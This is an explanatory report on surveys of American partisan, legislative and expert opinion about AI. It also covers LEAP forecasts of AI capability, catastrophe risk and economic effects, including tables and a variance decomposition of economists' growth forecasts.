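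Democrats were more pessimistic about all six areas of life in the table but barely more pessimistic overall. Perhaps people don't reach an overall judgement by adding up their views of each area. About a third of each party expected good and bad effects equally, and people with very different worries can give that same answer.

YouGov's figure counts only people who chose "very serious", so the gap might also arise because Democrats express the same worry more strongly. Annenberg's results count against this, as 22% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans expected a *very* negative overall impact, an even smaller gap than before. A more likely explanation is that YouGov asked only about risk, whereas Annenberg asked people to weigh good against bad. But the Wisconsin question was also only about risk, and it found no gap between the parties.

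The most plausible reading is therefore that the partisan gap really widened during 2026, in addition to varying by topic. In March 2026, YouGov found a middling gap, with 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned that some technology would end the human race, though the question did not single out AI. Asking the Wisconsin question again now would be an inexpensive way to check.

The AP-NORC question about pace is a special case because answering "too fast" comes close to endorsing a slowdown. Its 22-point gap is the same size as Annenberg's gap on regulation, and probably reflects in part what the parties think of government intervention.

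The parties agree more about the aims of AI policy than the headline figures suggest. In Labow's account of the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. About eight in ten adults supported the first two aims. However, the question did not mention any downside to human control.

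### Danger or priorities?

The parties differed in that poll over environmental harm and competition with other countries. Competition makes caution risky, because a country that slows down may fall behind.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June 2026 that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Only 14% of Republicans thought it unimportant, against 29% of Democrats. Although Democrats placed less importance on leading, they were more likely to believe that China is ahead (43%, against 30% of Republicans).

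(Party isn't the strongest predictor here. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 56% thought leadership extremely or very important. Among those under 30, 26% did.)

In a Politico poll summarized in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk. Donald Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead over other countries, including China. Someone could consistently think AI might kill everyone and want America to build it first if they believe that China would build it anyway, with less care.

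For much of 2025 and 2026, the parties seemed to agree about the danger and disagree about what to give up to avoid it. The September polls fit that pattern less well. YouGov found a 24-point gap over how serious the risks are, which is at least as large as the 20-point gap Pew found over leadership. The two disagreements may also reinforce each other, since wanting to win a race gives people a reason to play down its dangers, and those who fear the technology have a reason to doubt that the race is worth winning.

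### What moved the parties?

Democrats' views changed more than Republicans'. Democrats' concern about AI in Pew's series rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2025, and their lack of confidence in government regulation of it rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026. Republicans' views shifted by 9 points on each measure.

The positions of party leaders may influence their supporters' views of AI. The Washington Times (2026) connects recent changes in opinion with an administration that favours deregulation, new infrastructure and national competitiveness. It cites a May 2026 survey in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. However, people often misremember their past opinions, and other evidence suggests the opposite. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans were still the most trusting political group on AI, but the share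 who were trusting had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest decline of any group.

Many Republican voters want more AI regulation than their party's leaders do. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Republican congressional leaders twice tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI. Trump then signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Their survey for the Institute for Family Studies reached almost 6,200 Americans, with a focus on five Republican-leaning states and Michigan, and most respondents supported robust regulation and penalties for AI companies that cause harm. Toscano and Stone openly criticize the leadership's approach, so their wording deserves some suspicion. But Annenberg found similar views in the summer of 2026, when 58% of Republicans thought the government had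 done too little to regulate AI and 9% thought it had done too much.

Polls like these can't show whether leaders influence voters, voters influence leaders, or both respond to the same events. Testing this takes experiments in which researchers vary what they tell people about each party's position.

Partisan differences over AI may reflect people's jobs rather than party loyalty. Brookings (2026) found that 62 of the 100 American counties with the most AI-exposed workers voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. A county's vote doesn't reveal how its exposed workers voted, but data on individuals show a similar pattern. *The Politics of AI*, which draws on a Gallup panel of workers, reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education. After adjusting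 for occupation and industry as well, Republicans were slightly more likely to be frequent users. Democrats more often hold the kind of job where AI is already used. They were also more likely to fear losing their job or some of their hours to AI, at 35% compared with 21% of Republicans in Annenberg's spring survey.

The timing of the reversal is a problem for this account. Democrats and Republicans surely did not swap occupations between 2023 and 2026, so exposure could explain the reversal only if exposed workers took the threat much more seriously as AI improved. That is quite possible, and it would help explain the 16-point gap over jobs, but not the 21-point gap over the environment, which has little to do with anyone's occupation.

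### Theories of who wins and who loses

Some researchers think the politics of AI will depend less on general worry than on people's beliefs about how it affects the economy. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whether AI would help workers do their jobs or replace them, and whether it would change wages, prices, hiring and the quality of products. They then grouped the respondents using latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for people with similar patterns of answers.

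*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes four types of people. "Complementers" expect AI to enhance what workers can do, while "Substituters" expect it to replace workers. "Skeptics" doubt that it will have the promised effects, and "Uncertains" have not made up their minds.

These beliefs correlated with people's policy preferences and how they voted. Substituters were more likely to favour heavy regulation of AI, taxes on automation and limits on immigration. Dolan (2026) explains in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that people who saw AI as a threat preferred measures that delay job losses, while more optimistic people preferred measures that help workers adapt, such as retraining. Borwein and her colleagues conclude that AI already divides voters along existing party lines and that politicians could easily exploit this.

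But their survey took place in November 2023, when Republicans were the more concerned party in Pew's data, so the alignment they found may since have weakened or even reversed. The Substituters' wishes also don't fit well with either American party. Republicans favor limiting immigration, while Democrats are keener on regulating AI, so a politician who wanted to lead the Substituters would have to combine positions from both parties.

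Individual opinions are also not yet firmly settled. Annenberg asked the same people twice, about four months apart, about AI's overall impact. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. Ordinary noise in survey answers explains part of the difference, but some people may also have changed their minds. Magistro plans to survey 2,000 Americans in each of four rounds over 18 months. The Russell Sage Foundation, which is funding the project, notes that no existing dataset follows these beliefs over time.

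### Legislators and local officials

At first, politicians split only partly along party lines over AI, though they have stronger ties to their parties than most voters do. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed all 7,355 state legislators they could reach in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Given two options, 76% of the Democrats and 70% of the Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than a problem that would not be too difficult to address. About two-thirds of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties.

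Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the means. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or industry self-regulation. They were also about 31 points less supportive of building up the government's own AI expertise, and they ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among those legislators should listen to.

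Only about 2% of the legislators contacted responded, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error for a gap between them is roughly 16 points. The parties could therefore differ moderately on risk even though their responses were nearly the same. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is too large to be explained by chance.

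Jacobson and colleagues also followed four state laws through committee hearings and votes, which show how an argument about AI becomes partisan. One was a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied that the problem existed. The Republican sponsor then shifted his emphasis to transparency, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed the requirement that the software be free of bias, kept the public's right to inspect it, and passed the bill unanimously.

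In Illinois, by contrast, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. But two years later, a block of Republicans voted against an amendment that asked some of those employers to report their applicants' race and ethnicity, even though the amendment had no enforcement provisions.

Two Colorado bills suggest that legislators don't always split by party over AI rules, even when the rules are fairly strict and the debate involves racial bias. In 2021, a bill on discrimination in AI-based insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, after civil rights and consumer groups had testified on one side and insurers on the other. In 2022, the same legislature passed a fairly strict law on facial recognition with Republican support, including from some vocal opponents of the insurance bill.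 Racial bias came up in both debates, but in the facial recognition debate it was only one of several concerns, and six academics testified for the bill.

Jacobson and colleagues draw the idea of "subsystem shopping" from these cases. AI belongs to no single area of policy, so people who want to regulate it can present a bill as a matter of privacy, labour, civil rights or policing, depending on which has the most favourable politics. The researchers expect this choice to narrow as lobbying becomes more organised and detailed rules replace vague agreement. All four laws passed, so the cases provide less evidence about bills that failed because of party conflict. Still, the pattern resembles Annenberg's findings among the public in 2026, when people agreed much more about AI in general than about AI in connection with an older dispute.

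The release of ChatGPT may have briefly brought Democratic and Republican officials closer together on regulating AI. In surveys of local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023, Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently in both years, but Republicans moved notably towards majority support between the two surveys. Republican voters were also more concerned about AI than Democratic voters during that period.

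Holding office may itself be linked to views of AI. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The two groups differed systematically in how they thought AI would affect firms, consumers and workers, and these differences were associated with different policy preferences.

### Outside North America

In Europe, political scientists have linked the spread of industrial robots to greater support for the far right and for economic nationalism, which suggests that AI might also help populist parties. The early evidence for this is weak. *What is Work For?* (2026) covers four countries, including the United Kingdom, and groups people by what they want from work, such as money, community or status. Among people who work for status, those who felt more threatened by AI were not detectably more likely to vote for populists,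 although this group might seem the likeliest to rebel when a machine threatens their position. In the British data, those who felt more threatened were also not detectably further left or right on economic questions. These estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest effect.

Latin Americans who are pessimistic about the economy and distrust institutions tend to be more afraid of losing jobs to AI. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) uses surveys from 2017 to 2023 and sorts respondents into four groups by social background, economic expectations, political attitudes and trust in institutions, but not by their views of AI. The group it calls "Disillusioned Pessimists" feared losing jobs to AI the most. The differences between groups were small but persisted from survey to survey.

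## How do experts' expectations of AI differ from the public's?

AI experts mostly expect larger effects from AI than the public does, both good and bad. They forecast more capable systems and assign a higher probability to a serious AI-caused disaster, but they are also more likely to think AI will benefit the United States overall. The best evidence comes from LEAP, because its experts and members of the public answer the same precisely worded questions.

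### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel five or six questions about once a month since June 2025. In the first three surveys, or "waves", Murphy and colleagues heard from 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees and 68 economists. They looked for people governments would be likely to consult, such as the most cited AI researchers and staff of well-known think tanks. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, whose forecasts in past tournaments (mostly about geopolitics) were unusually accurate, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

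Each question comes with *resolution criteria*, which are rules set in advance for deciding how a forecast turned out. For example, the researchers ask what percentage of US ride-hailing trips driverless vehicles will provide in 2030, rather than whether driverless taxis will become common. Where no suitable statistic exists, the panel later judges the outcome itself.

Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. Accurate forecasters can also win prizes, which the researchers award using a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives people the best expected score when they state what they really believe. The best-known one, the Brier score, sets a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a penalty of

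0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

If they exaggerate and say 100%, they expect a penalty of 0.30. The incentive is weak for questions about 2050 or 2100, because nobody can collect a prize for decades.

LEAP's public sample is its weakest part. Its members are volunteers from an online research platform, and most had already worked on the institute's longer projects. The researchers weight the sample's answers by age, sex, race, income, education and party, but not by interest in AI or forecasting.

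### Capability

Murphy and colleagues compared experts and the public on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. The public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of them, more in 21%, and about the same in the rest. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, with each date and percentile counted separately, so they are weaker evidence than 68 separate questions would provide.

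Experts and the public differ widely on some forecasts. In 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Experts also expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the public.

Even so, the two groups' predictions overlap a great deal. On an average question, a randomly chosen expert predicts more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

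In 2026 the researchers also asked about harms and benefits. The table includes results from two later waves, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The first four rows give each group's median forecast, and the last four give the share of each group that holds a given view.

| Question | Asked in | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
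|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 2025 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of new US drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 2025 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 that AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2026 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 2026 | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
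| AI will make people better at solving problems | 2026 | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people better at difficult decisions | 2026 | 58.3% | – | 36.9% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 2026 | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The third row uses a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. All three groups expected a similar record by the end of the year: 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. They disagreed about later years. The public's forecasts imply that the record would double in eight months and then take another ten years to reach eight hours. Experts expected a much milder slowdown. Before the survey closed,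 METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's forecast for December.

The public sometimes expects more of AI than experts do. In 2025, the public predicted that AI-discovered drugs would make up 2.5% of new drug sales in 2027, while experts predicted 1.6%.

Another apparent exception comes from a question about a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The average answer was 26% among the public and 23% among experts, and the first version of the LEAP paper reported these figures as probabilities. But the question asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. An expected share of votes isn't the probability of an outcome, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the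 candidate will win. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records. The public may still think rapid progress more likely than experts do, but these answers aren't evidence of that.

### Harm and benefit

The harm question in the table has a fairly low threshold. Fifty deaths would qualify, which is fewer than in many airliner crashes, and so would $100 billion in damage without any deaths. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Both groups gave even odds that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. A person could therefore give a high probability without fearing that AI will escape human control, just by expecting that people will soon rely on AI for many things and that some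 of them will go wrong.

In these surveys, experts gave an AI-caused disaster a much higher chance than the public did, but a few weeks earlier they had been 15 percentage points more likely than the public to expect a good overall effect. These views are compatible, since people can expect both great benefits and serious harms from AI. Describing experts only as worried or only as optimistic would therefore be incomplete. Optimism was also not universal among them, as 42.5% did not expect a positive effect.

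Experts are pessimistic about some of AI's effects. About two-thirds thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, almost the same share as among the public.

### How a risk belief depends on a capability belief

In the survey of May and June 2026, the researchers also asked about a much larger disaster, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. They asked for separate forecasts for a world where AI progress up to 2030 is slow and one where it is rapid. In the slow world, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid world, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

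| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These numbers show how two people can disagree about risk without disagreeing about how dangerous any particular kind of AI would be. Suppose both accept the bottom row, and leave out worlds between slow and rapid. If q is the probability that someone gives to rapid progress, their overall risk by 2100 is

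q × 10% + (1 − q) × 2%

A person who thinks rapid progress is 80% likely puts the risk at 8.4%, while someone who thinks it is 10% likely puts the risk at 2.8%. The first estimate is three times as high as the second, but arguing about whether advanced AI would be safe would not bring the two people closer, because they already agree about that.

Capability beliefs can't account for every disagreement, however. Whatever q is, the formula gives an answer between 2% and 10%. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' estimate was far below that range and the worried group's far above it, although both groups expected very capable AI by 2100. They must have disagreed about what such AI would do. (Their question covered a somewhat different set of outcomes, but not different enough to explain a gap of that size.)

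The experts' written explanations suggest one source of this second kind of disagreement. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. But some experts expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

The speed of AI progress matters less for some other harms. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, a 52% increase rather than a fivefold one. Criminals can already do a lot of damage with today's AI. For a catastrophe on the 10% scale from any cause, the median expert attributed about 30% of this century's risk to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid.

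The public expects less progress in AI than experts do, which could explain why it thinks an AI-caused disaster is less likely. If so, most of the gap between the two groups should disappear when both consider the same scenario.

### Pew's comparison

LEAP's public sample consists of volunteers, so a survey with a random sample is a valuable check. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 5,410 adults from Pew's probability panel with 1,013 experts living in the United States. Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and 12% of those on the list responded. They are less eminent than LEAP's experts: 40% were students, and 66% worked at a college or university. Pew surveyed both groups between August and October 2024.

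| View | Experts | Public | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% | 52 |
| Positive for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| Positive for medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| Positive for the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% | 36 |
| Positive for the news people get | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Positive for elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |
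| Major harm to humans is very or extremely likely | 20% | 35% | −15 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US | 39% | 64% | −25 |

Similar shares of experts expected AI's overall effect to be positive in both projects, 56% in Pew's survey and 57.5% in LEAP. The public's share was 17% in Pew's survey and 42% in LEAP. Public opinion didn't become positive enough between 2024 and 2026 to explain that difference. In February 2026, 40% of Americans expected AI to make society worse, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, and Pew's figures for men and women imply that only about 16% expected it to be good for society. Part of the difference may come from the answer options, since Pew let people say that the effects would be equally good and bad, or that they weren't sure. The rest probably comes from LEAP's use of volunteers, since people who enjoy making forecasts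 for a research institute may like technology more than the general public does. Pew's 39-point gap is therefore a better guide than LEAP's 15-point gap to how much experts and the public differ in overall optimism.

Experts are more optimistic than the public about employment overall, but they are at least as likely to expect job losses in some occupations. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* reports that 73% of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and that experts were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%). Experts may be more optimistic overall because they think more about the new jobs that could replace the old ones. A third of them thought AI would make little difference to the total number of jobs, and 19% expected the total to rise.

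Experts and the public share many worries about AI. In Pew's report (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each were highly concerned about biased decisions. Majorities of both groups feared that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much.

**The gap between men and women** is much larger among experts than among the public. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. The expert sample included only about 210 women, but the margin of error for the 27-point gap is still about 8 points. Sex explains about 5% of the variance in this answer among experts and 2% among the public.

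Women made up 21% of the experts surveyed. If they had made up half, with the same opinions, about 50% of experts would have been positive about AI instead of 56%. The low share of women therefore accounts for around 6 points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. Female experts were still considerably more positive than men in the general public.

Female experts were also far more worried than male experts about bias, misuse of data and inaccurate information. Only 27% of the women thought AI designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of the men. Another possible reason for the difference between them is that men and women attend different conferences. Pew's list included both technical meetings and ones on fairness and ethics, whose speakers presumably spend more time on what goes wrong.

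### Why do experts and the public differ?

In LEAP, experts thought an AI-caused disaster more likely than the public did, but in Pew's survey they were less likely than the public to expect "major harm to humans". Different readings of the question probably explain the difference. LEAP's question specified a threshold, while Pew's left people to decide what counts as major. An expert may take "major harm" to mean a disaster for humanity as a whole, while someone else may think of lost jobs or children who can't write. The experts and the dates also differed, so the wording may not explain everything. Different readings also can't explain why experts and the public disagree about something as exact as the percentage of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars.

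**Knowledge** is a better explanation for the gap in capability beliefs. Some of Pew's questions were about AI as it was in 2024, and 51% of experts but only 19% of the public thought it would drive better than professional drivers. Events have also given some support to experts' higher expectations. In the institute's 2022 tournament, a small group of experts expected faster progress than about 80 superforecasters did, and progress by 2025 exceeded both groups' expectations.

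Murphy and colleagues compared members of their public sample who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had done badly, and neither group systematically expected more progress. This counts against confusion or low effort as the reason the public differs from experts, since better forecasters should then have been closer to the experts' view. However, a skilled forecaster may still know little about AI. The public's uncertainty doesn't explain its lack of optimism either. When Pew's "not sure" answers are left out, 60% of experts and 20% of the public expected a positive effect, a gap as wide as before.

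Experts may not always expect more capable AI than the public does. In Pew's survey, 40% of the public expected AI to think for itself within 20 years, while 48% of experts called this unlikely. Experts may define thinking more strictly.

Self-selection surely plays some part, since people who find AI pointless or sinister seldom choose to spend their careers on it. Among Pew's experts, 57% of those under 30 and 54% of those aged 45 and over were optimistic about AI's effect on the country. The similarity suggests that people were already hopeful when they entered the field, rather than becoming so over years of work, but the evidence is weak because the older experts entered a very different field.

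Superforecasters, whom the researchers chose for their accuracy and not for any interest in AI, were even more likely than experts to expect AI to have a good effect on the country. In 2025, their forecasts of AI progress were statistically indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of comparisons. This suggests that experts are not optimistic only because optimists go into AI, since superforecasters would then resemble the public. Superforecasters also spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public. Careful outsiders can apparently reach much the same expectations as people in the field, though superforecasters may share other traits with AI experts, such as education or a liking for technology.

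**Income and job security** fit best with the answers about personal benefit, where experts and the public differed most. 25% of experts were highly concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 56% of the public. Among the public, better-off people are also more hopeful about what AI will do for them. But present income can't be the main reason for experts' confidence. Experts under 30, many of them presumably students on modest incomes, were at least as likely to expect a personal benefit as older ones (81%, compared with 75% of those aged 45 and over), though they may be counting on well-paid careers. Financial security is also no obvious reason to expect higher scores on mathematics problems or to think an AI-caused disaster more likely.

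## Does an expert's field predict their beliefs about AI?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates from earlier work that only partly fit the common expectation that economists doubt AI and computer scientists believe in it. In line with that expectation, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said it could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. But Anton Korinek, also an economist, has modelled an economy with very advanced AI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year.

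Many computer scientists have doubts too. In a survey of 475 members of the main American AI society, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most tasks (cited in O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

When researchers survey whole professions rather than famous individuals, they find that people in different fields expect nearly the same progress in AI. These groups differ more clearly on what capable AI would do to the economy.

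### Four professions in one panel

LEAP offers the best test, because its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers all answer the same questions. The LEAP researchers compared all six pairs of professions on each of the 68 forecasts they had used for experts and the public, which gave 408 comparisons. In 32 of them (7.8%) the difference was significant at the 5% level, which means that a gap so large would arise less than 5% of the time if the two professions held the same views. Chance alone would produce about 20 such results. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the professions do not differ systematically.

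The 12 extra significant results may not mean much, because the comparisons aren't independent. The same people made all the forecasts, often several for one question, so a few unusually hopeful economists could affect dozens of comparisons at once. If the comparisons were independent, 32 or more significant results would turn up by chance only about 1% of the time.

A test can also miss differences that exist. Its *power* is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. With groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest difference that a test like this detects 80% of the time is about

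2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely individual forecasts spread around their average. With 60 people in each group, that comes to 0.51. With all 68 of LEAP's economists and all 76 of its computer scientists, it comes to 0.47.

Half a standard deviation is a large gap. If computer scientists expected that much more progress than economists, a randomly chosen computer scientist would give the higher forecast about 64% of the time. The gap between experts and the public is smaller, at 58% on the same measure. If economists and computer scientists differed by that smaller amount, any single comparison would fail to detect it about 60% of the time.

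The number of comparisons partly makes up for this weakness. If every pair of professions differed as much as experts and the public do, at least 40% of the comparisons would have been significant, but only 8% were. That rate is consistent with professions typically differing by about a tenth of a standard deviation, though the gaps could be larger on a few questions.

### Economists and AI experts on the economy

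Any difference between economists and other groups would most likely appear in forecasts of the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

Respondents gave probabilities for the slow and rapid scenarios for 2030 described in the previous section, and for a moderate one. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. Respondents then forecast the American economy, first overall and then assuming a given scenario had come true. The last row of the table shows the share who supported a policy, and the other rows show median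 forecasts.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
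| Wealth share of the richest tenth in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Support a federal job guarantee | 14% | 35% | 29% | 57% |

Economists and AI experts barely differ on how likely rapid progress is, and no group's overall forecast for growth strays far from the recent rate of 2.4%. They part ways over what follows if progress is rapid. Growth of 5.3% a year, the AI experts' figure, would double the economy in 13 years. At the economists' 3.5%, doubling would take 20. (The public's 19% chance of rapid progress needs some caution, because a person with no idea may simply divide 100% fairly evenly among three scenarios.)

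The economists expect rapid progress to lower labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. But the economists' growth forecast is still below the average of 4.1% between 1951 and 1973. The reason they gave most often for their caution was slow adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably.

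Views on policy differ far more than forecasts do. The public is four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, even though the two groups expect fairly similar growth and employment. AI experts' support falls in between. Economists may know more about how such programmes work, or they may care about different things, but the forecasts don't show which explanation is right.

Only 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, more often European and less widely published than those invited, and only two came from the list of famous economists. Weighting the answers by experience and continent made little difference to the results.

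In February 2026, LEAP put a shorter version of the survey to its own panel, which also includes computer scientists. Their median forecasts allow a direct comparison:

| | Economists (54) | Industry and policy experts (126) | Computer scientists (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 20% | 23% | 15% |
| Annual GDP growth to 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
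| Labour force participation in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | 52% | 50% |

The computer scientists thought rapid progress slightly less likely than the economists did, contrary to the stereotype, but they expected such progress to have larger effects on growth and work. Judging by the spread of answers, the 2-point gap between the two groups' forecasts of growth by 2030 is probably too large to be chance, although the middle halves of their answers overlap.

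Economists in the LEAP survey gave rapid progress a 20% chance, while those surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave it 10%. This 10-point gap between two samples of economists is larger than the 5-point gap between economists and computer scientists within LEAP. The LEAP survey took place later on average, and its economists were mostly professors with a record in AI, so either timing or recruitment could explain the difference.

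### What do economists disagree about?

Two economists who forecast different growth rates may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how the same AI would affect growth. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that economists disagree mainly about capability. Karger and colleagues tested this with a *variance decomposition*, which splits the spread of possible outcomes into parts that sum to the total.

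They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters:

| | Chance of scenario | Expected growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, rapid progress | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 |
| A, slower progress | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| B, rapid progress | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 |
| B, slower progress | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 |

The calculation starts by pooling A and B, whose average chance of rapid progress is 25%. Pooled growth under rapid progress is 7.6%, closer to A's figure than to B's because A considers that scenario four times as likely. Pooled growth under slower progress is 2.24%.

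**Which scenario will happen?** The variance that comes from not knowing this is

0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39

Some of this variance comes from disagreement between A and B about AI progress. If both use the pooled growth figures but keep their own probabilities, A expects growth of 4.38% and B expects 2.78%. The variance of two equally weighted numbers is the square of half their difference, which here is 0.65. The remaining 4.74 comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about how AI will progress.

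A and B also disagree about how fast the economy will grow in a given scenario, by 2 points if progress is rapid and by 0.4 points if it is slower. This disagreement adds 0.19 when weighted by how likely each scenario is and how much each forecaster counts in it. Their own uncertainty about growth within a scenario adds the average of the squared standard deviations, 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.

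The total is 6.05. The next table shows the four parts as percentages, beside the results for the real economists' forecasts of growth to 2030.

| Source of variation | A and B | Real economists |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about AI progress | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 11% | 0.3% |
| Own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 3% | 16.1% |

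A and B mostly disagree about AI, but among the real economists, disagreement about AI progress makes up only about 2% of all disagreement (0.3 out of 16.4). The rest concerns what AI would do to the economy. AI experts show the same pattern, most strongly in their forecasts about work. For labour force participation in 2050, their disagreement about the outcome within a given scenario accounts for 62% of all variation, and disagreement about AI progress accounts for less than 1%.

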